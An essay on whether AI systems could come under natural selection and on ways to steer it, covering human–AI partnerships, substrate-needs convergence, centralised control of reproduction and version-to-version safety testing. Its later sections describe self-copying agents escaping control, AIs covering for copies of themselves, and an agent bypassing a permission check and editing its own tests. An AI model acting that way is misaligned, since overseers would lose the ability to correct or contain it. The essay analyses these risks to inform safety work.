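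For selection to act on a human and an AI as a pair, dependence wouldn't be enough. The pair as a whole would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions, so that new pairs inherited the features of old ones. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes a simple rule that would meet them, under which everyone must carry an AI device and parents must copy the contents of theirs onto their children's. If one family's AI gave unusually good medical advice, more of the family's children might survive, each with a copy of that AI. If every child instead got the latest model from a shop, an AI's success would have nothing to do with the family's, and the two wouldn't evolve as a unit.

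Rainey calls such an outside rule a scaffold and illustrates its effect with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers mixed two strains that differed only in colour, red and green, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, used each to start two new ones, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mix, both strains survived. Selecting whole partnerships can therefore protect the slower partner, as humans would be in a partnership with AI. But the researchers had to apply the rule in every round. Theory suggests that partners could evolve ways to keep the balance without it, but this experiment didn't test that.

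Rainey's version for families has a timing problem, because selection on families works over human generations of about 25 years. If a new model came out every six weeks, more than 200 would appear in that time, and few parents would choose to give a child the oldest. The copying rule would therefore have to be strict, and Rainey himself worries that a state or religious group could use it to plant algorithms that serve its own ends.

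Companies might start to evolve by natural selection sooner. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, training methods and decision-making in a portable AI system, somebody could copy it to a new site and hire people to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent, which would answer much of Yudkowsky's objection that companies can't reliably copy their culture. Competition could then favour whichever combinations of people and AI left the most offspring. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

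The 2025 article, whose opening paragraphs Bownds (2025) reprints in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, imagines a worldwide AI system spread through society that advises people and learns from them but never reproduces. By Rainey's 2026 account, such a system could change which humans did well, but humans and AI would not form a new evolutionary individual unless the combination itself reproduced.

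In such a merger, humans would probably lose independence. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and most cells in a body no longer found lineages of their own. The two microbes also ended up unequal. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect us.

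Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But people, unlike mitochondria, have interests of their own, which the stability of the whole may not protect. Mitochondria also have a protection that a worker replaced by AI lacks, because most complex cells can't live without them. Humans would have similar protection only as long as their partnership with AI couldn't reproduce without them.

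## Does evolution give any assurance of a good outcome, and can it be steered?

Hochberg takes some comfort from earlier mergers in evolution, which led to more complex and stable forms of life. Darwin was more confident, predicting near the end of *On the Origin of Species* that bodies and minds "will tend to progress towards perfection". If he was right, and if the rule also covers machines, people could let AI designs compete and expect a good outcome.

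### Reasons for hope

Evolution's record is impressive. Life began with molecules that did little more than copy themselves, and about four billion years later it includes humans, who nurse their sick and compose string quartets. Cooperation evolved many times, even among organisms unaware that they were cooperating. Human societies have also improved in some ways, over a much shorter time. People live longer than their ancestors did, and slavery, once legal in most of the world, now has almost no defenders.

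Another argument for a good outcome is that markets may select for safe AI. So far, AI systems have had to please buyers rather than escape predators, and few buyers want an assistant that deletes their files. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. If that is right, and buyers who want safe products control it, more selection should make AI safer. But the argument only covers faults that buyers notice and mind, not harm to other people or faults that buyers enjoy, such as flattery.

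Winning shows only that a design left more copies than its rivals in a particular environment, so it doesn't support the bolder argument that whatever wins deserves to. Brambles can take over an abandoned garden without deserving it more than the roses did. Moravec was fairly relaxed about robots displacing us because he considered them our progeny, and some effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, welcome machine dominance as the next step in evolution. People who welcome machine successors usually expect them to be wiser, happier or more creative than we are. In that case, those qualities would make the outcome good, rather than the winning itself, and somebody still has to show that competition favours them.

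### How evolution could remove what makes life worth having

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom doubted that evolution gives any assurance of a good outcome. He called faith in evolutionary progress Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. One problem with relying on past progress is that only a lineage that produced intelligent observers can look back on its history. If life began on a million planets and advanced beyond slime on only one, that planet's inhabitants would see nothing but progress in their past, even though progress had been extremely unlikely.

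A trend can also end when the conditions that caused it change. Each of our ancestors needed memory, language and judgment, partly because hunters couldn't hire others to remember things for them. Bostrom describes two futures in which such conditions have changed. Technology and wealth keep growing in both, but what people value about life disappears.

In the first scenario, people have become software and can buy mental abilities as services. Someone might stop doing arithmetic because a specialist program does it better, then hire a program to put her thoughts into words and another to study her goals and run her life accordingly. Some people keep doing these things themselves, much as people today knit their own sweaters, but they are less efficient and are outcompeted. Eventually the economy might consist of specialised programs trading with one another, none of them conscious.

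This depends on whether consciousness requires the kind of integrated mind that outsourcing would break up. If any sufficiently intelligent process is conscious, the trading programs might have experiences too, though these could be very unlike ours. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to rule out either possibility.

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but have no fun. Humour, music, dancing and sport take time and energy, and evolution may have favoured them partly as displays. A good dancer, for example, shows potential mates and allies that she is healthy and has energy to spare. Digital minds might prove their abilities with less effort, for instance by letting a buyer inspect their code. If so, selection would favour minds that gave up these activities and worked without a break on tiny improvements in output. Millidge's point that competition gave us our rich values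 doesn't answer this, because those values may have lasted only while they were useful. Minds could also put off having fun until the competition ended, but if it never ended, they would never have any.

Bostrom proposes changing which minds do well. Suppose minds that make time for fun increase their wealth by 4.5% a year, and minds that only work increase theirs by 5%. If both groups start with equal wealth, the fun-loving minds will own less than 1% as much as the others after 1,000 years. A yearly tax of about 0.5% on the wealth of the minds that only work would cancel the difference in growth rates.

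But the tax works only if every country collects it. If one country refuses, and minds there that only work hold 1% of the world's wealth, they will own half of it after about 960 years. In an economy of fast digital minds that achieved a year's worth of this growth every week, it would take less than 19 years. Bostrom therefore thought that preventing such outcomes might require a singleton. In his later essay on singletons, he argued that a good one could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable in a world with many independent powers at the top.

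### Would machines make the world uninhabitable for us?

Even a singleton wouldn't save us, according to a more pessimistic argument called substrate-needs convergence. It comes from the philosopher Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen. A substrate is the physical material that something runs on, such as silicon chips for AI or living cells for people. Landry and Ellen claim that any self-sustaining AI would gradually create conditions that suit its machinery and kill us, however friendly it was at the start. Ellen sets out the argument in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*:

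1. Some future AI maintains itself without people. It runs its own mines, chip factories and power stations.
2. Its parts wear out, so it must keep making new ones. The parts and the code they store vary, and some variants lead to more copies of themselves than others do. Selection follows, even if the whole system looks like a single AI.
3. Selection acts on everything a variant does in the world, including effects that nobody intended or measured.
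4. Machines and people need different conditions. Making chips involves melting silicon at around 1,400°C and using toxic chemicals, and machines can survive a wider range of temperatures and pressures than we can. Most changes that helped machines to spread would therefore be bad for us.
5. A control system has to detect what is happening, model it, predict the effects, compare them with what people need, and make corrections. It can do this for only a tiny share of all effects, and errors at each step make the next one worse. Harmful variants that it misses keep spreading.

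Ellen concludes that a self-sustaining AI would cause human extinction within hundreds of years at most.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts substrate-needs convergence, which comes from selection outside the AI, with instrumental convergence, which comes from optimisation inside it. Substrate-needs convergence doesn't require any part of the AI to want more machines or understand why it is making them. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, takes no position on whether the argument is true, though the summary's author became less sceptical after understanding the argument better.

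Ellen uses *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, to show how something simple can redirect a much cleverer host. An infected rat loses its fear of the smell of cats, a cat eats it, and the parasite reproduces inside the cat. So intelligence doesn't guarantee an animal control over everything inside it. But rats have lived with the parasite for a very long time without dying out.

Ellen's comparison with the immune system is better. Evolution preserves our immune system because it helps us survive and have children. Safeguards that protect humans would not help a self-sustaining AI survive or reproduce. They would take resources and block variants that could otherwise have spread, so selection would tend to gradually remove them. Berglas similarly argues that a goal becomes overhead once nobody rewards it, but Ellen applies the argument to every component of a machine economy.

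### Has anyone shown that this is inevitable?

The most common objection is that intelligent agents can hold to a norm even when they would benefit from breaking it. One critic gave the example of India, where many Hindus have refused to eat beef for thousands of years. An AI civilization might likewise treat the living world as sacred. Ellen replies that a few thousand years is very short in evolutionary terms, that cows give people milk, and that cows and people need much the same environment. He adds that almost every part of the AI population would have to restrain itself, because any part that didn't could keep growing in ways that harm us.

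He is right that the cows are a poor comparison. But universal restraint isn't necessary if the parts that follow the norm can stop those that break it. Human societies don't need everyone to be honest, only enough honest people to keep thieves from taking over. Similarly, a harmful variant that would otherwise grow by 5% each round slowly dies out if the rest of the system removes one in twenty copies each round.

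Ellen can answer that selection will favour variants that the controllers can't find. This is a real danger, but a variant can also escape removal by becoming harmless. For people to die out, some variants must do enough damage to kill everyone and still go unnoticed or unopposed, and the more damage they do, the harder that becomes.

The weakest step in the argument is from "no controller can track everything" to "no controller can keep people alive". A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting who will open a window. An AI looking after humans could measure a fairly small number of things we need, such as breathable air, clean water, farmland and a tolerable temperature. If one of them started to deteriorate, the AI could act without having foreseen the cause, though it would need enough power to stop whatever was doing the damage. Some harm is also slow and hard to trace. Countries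 eventually phased out leaded petrol, but it took decades after doctors first warned about it.

Readers of Ellen's essay also asked why a single, well-aligned superintelligence couldn't store its goals in many places and repair any errors. He replied that its components would still form an evolving population. The same is true of a human body, where cancer is a form of selection among cells. But whales have roughly a thousand times as many cells as people and don't seem to get much more cancer, so large populations of parts can evolve good defences. Ellen could say that whales evolved these defences because cancer hurts whales, whereas harm to humans wouldn't hurt an AI. But an AI's designers could build in defences that evolution wouldn't produce, and an AI that cared about us would have reason to maintain them.

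Whether disaster is inevitable also depends on how the risk changes over time. Ellen's standard for safety, an acceptably low chance of extinction over about 500 years, is reasonable. A constant risk of one in a thousand each year would fail it badly, with a 39% chance of disaster over that period. Keeping the total below 1% would require a risk of about one in 50,000 a year. Any constant risk makes disaster certain eventually, but if the risk were 1% in the first century and halved each century after that, the total chance of disaster would stay below 2% forever.

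Ellen expects control to get harder because a larger system has more effects to track. But a larger system can also put more effort into control, and he doesn't show whether the effects would grow faster than that effort. One reader thought selection might be so weak, and a superintelligence so good at correcting errors, that selection would have no measurable effect before the sun died.

Ellen admits that he can't calculate the actual rates. He supports a limit of a few centuries by saying that technology's energy use has grown exponentially for about 1,000 years and that, if this continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. A rough check makes this argument hard to believe. Reaching that temperature would take more than 100,000 times as much energy as people use now, which means growth of about 3% a year for 400 years. If energy use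 had already grown at that rate for 1,000 years, the world would have used about three watts in the year 1026. Growth has been much faster in the last two centuries than before, but we can't assume it will continue for another four. The forecast also applies to any growing industry, so it isn't evidence about how quickly AI would evolve.

Nobody has shown that substrate-needs convergence is inevitable. Ellen has a good case that a self-sustaining machine economy would contain selection pressures against human needs, and that somebody would have to keep resisting them. He hasn't shown that resisting them would be impossible, or that the resistance would fail within centuries.

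The argument also applies only if someone builds a fully self-sustaining AI, which Ellen doesn't expect in the next few years. He mentions Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never build one, because the supply chains would be enormously expensive and a company can't lay off machines in a recession. Human workers also adapt to surprises, heal on their own and find their own food. If Krawczuk is right, ordinary commercial caution could keep companies relying on people for a long time, though he expects them to use machine learning to weaken workers' bargaining power.

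### Controlling who reproduces

Natural selection stops if any of Lewontin's conditions fails. It can also continue safely if it favours traits that people want. Proposals for steering AI evolution try to do one or the other.

The most direct way to steer evolution among AI systems is to control their reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend keeping it under centralized human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". Designs could still vary and pass on their traits, but only human decisions, not a design's own ability to spread, would affect how many copies it left.

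The case for centralizing control rests partly on how many people or groups hold a model's weights. Suppose a million people hold the weights of a capable model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a version that copies itself. The chance of at least one release is about 63% a year. If ten laboratories hold the weights instead, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance of at least one release is about 1% a year.

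But absolute control would end the open release of powerful models, because nobody can limit how often people copy a file they have downloaded. Small companies and university researchers would lose access, and whoever ran the central authority would have great power over everyone else. The authority would also have to work nearly perfectly, since a single release of a good enough self-copying system could start an evolving population outside its control.

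Even perfect control would only guarantee that AI stayed in a breeder scenario, and people can breed dangerous AI. Müller and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which increases this risk. An agent that can rent its own servers and write its own tools is more useful than one that has to ask permission, but it is also harder to contain. A central authority under pressure to deliver economic growth might also choose the more useful agent.

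### Designing better motives

Hendrycks would also change what selection favours. He discusses several safeguards, starting with better objectives for training AI. Poor objectives can backfire. In Paris in 1908, a dog was supposedly given a steak for rescuing a drowning child from the Seine, and then began pushing other children in and rescuing them.

Even a well-designed objective can do damage if an AI pursues it too successfully. Hendrycks worries that very helpful systems could leave people unable to manage without them, and that AI companions could weaken real friendships. So he also proposes giving AI something like a conscience, a component that can stop it from doing harm whatever its main objective. If every copy inherited a working conscience, harmful designs would appear less often. But a conscience sometimes blocks profitable actions, so selection will work against it if competitors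 can operate without one.

Hendrycks wants institutions that penalise bad behaviour. In some human groups, members band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, and he suggests that AIs could do the same to an AI that tried to seize power. Such a coalition could act much faster than human regulators. But it would protect us only if its members thought we were worth protecting, since AIs could keep each other in check while ignoring what happened to people. Copies of the same design might also protect one another instead of reporting misconduct.

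Hendrycks doesn't think any one safeguard is enough. He compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If four safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous designs, and their failures are independent, only one dangerous design in 10,000 gets past all four. But selection makes independence hard to maintain. People copy the designs that get through, so later designs will tend to inherit the traits that got earlier ones past all four. The number of safeguards matters less if nobody changes them once designs start getting through.

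### Setting limits on evolvability

Regulators can't control evolution in AI unless they can tell when it might begin. Rana and Singh propose an assessment that asks whether a system can:

- create new copies of itself
- pass on its prompts, memories, tools or code
- change what it passes on
- face pressures that favour some versions over others
- act on the outside world, for example through a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

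They say this is becoming urgent because agents can already revise their own prompts, skills and memories during a single long run. Developers of high-impact agents would have to record where each prompt, memory and modified model came from. They could release an agent only if, for example, it couldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and they had tested that they could shut it down in unfamiliar situations. They would also digitally sign every variant so that they could withdraw it.

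The records and signatures mainly target heredity. They let people find an agent's descendants and withdraw approval from all of them, which would be valuable after a fault was discovered, but they don't stop the agent from passing on its traits. Keeping such records would also be tedious and expensive, especially for small developers. And revoking a signature does nothing on a computer that doesn't check signatures, such as one run by a criminal who wants his agents to spread.

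Another weakness of the proposal is that Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are yes-or-no rules. An ordinary coding assistant might keep notes, rewrite its own tools, browse the web and be replaced by a better version if it performs badly. Such an assistant meets every criterion except the ability to copy itself, so a regulator would need to decide whether meeting four out of five is dangerous. A low threshold could cover a large share of commercial software, but a high one might not catch a system until it was ready to escape.

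### Checking safety from one version to the next

A lineage of AIs can become less safe even when each version passes its safety tests. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, therefore propose testing individual versions, the effect of each update, the trend over many updates, and the spread of faults to descendants. If testers can't detect an update that raises the rate of harmful actions by less than 10%, twenty successive updates that each raise it by 9% would all pass, but together they would make harmful actions 5.6 times as common. Comparing the latest version with the original would easily reveal the increase.

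Gong and colleagues also show how to measure whether the choice of updates is making a system more dangerous. If developers consider several possible updates, let rₖ be the measured risk of update k, qₖ its share of the proposals, and pₖ its share of the updates they accept. The effect of selection on risk is:

Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

For example, suppose one proposed update leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another 30% of the time, an average of 20%. If the developers' scoring system always picks the riskier update, perhaps because it finishes more tasks, selection has raised the risk ten percentage points above that average. This increase is the selection term of the Price equation, with harm as the trait. Measuring it could give regulators an early warning, but only if developers kept and tested the updates they rejected as well as those they accepted.

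To prevent harmful updates from spreading, Gong and colleagues recommend limits on what a system may change about itself. A coding agent could propose new skills but couldn't edit its own security tests. New versions would stay isolated until they passed the tests, and the system that proposed a change couldn't also approve it. Developers would keep track of what descended from each change so that they could repair the damage from a harmful one.

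Repairing an AI system may not undo the effects of what it has already done. Suppose a coding agent finds a way around a permission check, saves it as a reusable skill, and produces work that developers use to train the next model. Deleting the skill does not change the new model. Similarly, if an agent controls a power grid, restoring its old software won't bring the power back on after a blackout.

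These checks remove some dangerous variation and make it harder for the rest to pass to later versions. Gong and colleagues acknowledge problems they don't solve. Updates that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Nobody knows how many faults a test suite has missed. If the AI system that judges updates also changes, better safety scores might only mean that the judge has become more lenient.

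Checking updates will get harder as AI development speeds up, since there will be more of them and less time for each. Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that automated monitors flag. Developers could hand more of the checking to AI, but AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check.

### Limiting the competition itself

All these safeguards take money or time, so a developer who adopts them may fall behind one who doesn't. An agreement that binds all the major developers could remove that disadvantage. Designs would still vary and pass on their traits, but recklessness would no longer help a design spread. Developers might agree to slow down, meet the same safety standards, or never release AI that can copy itself.

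Slowing AI development would immediately mean a longer wait for its benefits, including new medicines. Agreements to slow down also give each party a reason to cheat. If breaking the rules is worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors have a 20% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed $50 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. Better inspections could lower the necessary penalty, but software is much easier to hide than missiles, and a state that thinks AI will decide the next war may not care about any fine.

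Bostrom's singleton would solve the enforcement problem most completely, because it would have no rivals to fall behind. It would also be the most dangerous remedy if it went wrong. Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. In a competitive world, people can leave a bad employer, emigrate from a bad country or buy from someone else, but under a bad singleton they would have nowhere else to go. The power it used to stop harmful competition would also let it stop any opposition.

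Narrower agreements carry less of this risk. States could jointly ban self-copying AI without giving anyone authority over the rest of life, much as they banned chemical weapons without forming a world government. But that ban wouldn't stop companies and ministries from gradually handing their decisions to obedient AI. Preventing that would require limits on how ordinary organizations use AI every day, which would be much harder to negotiate and need far more intrusive inspections.
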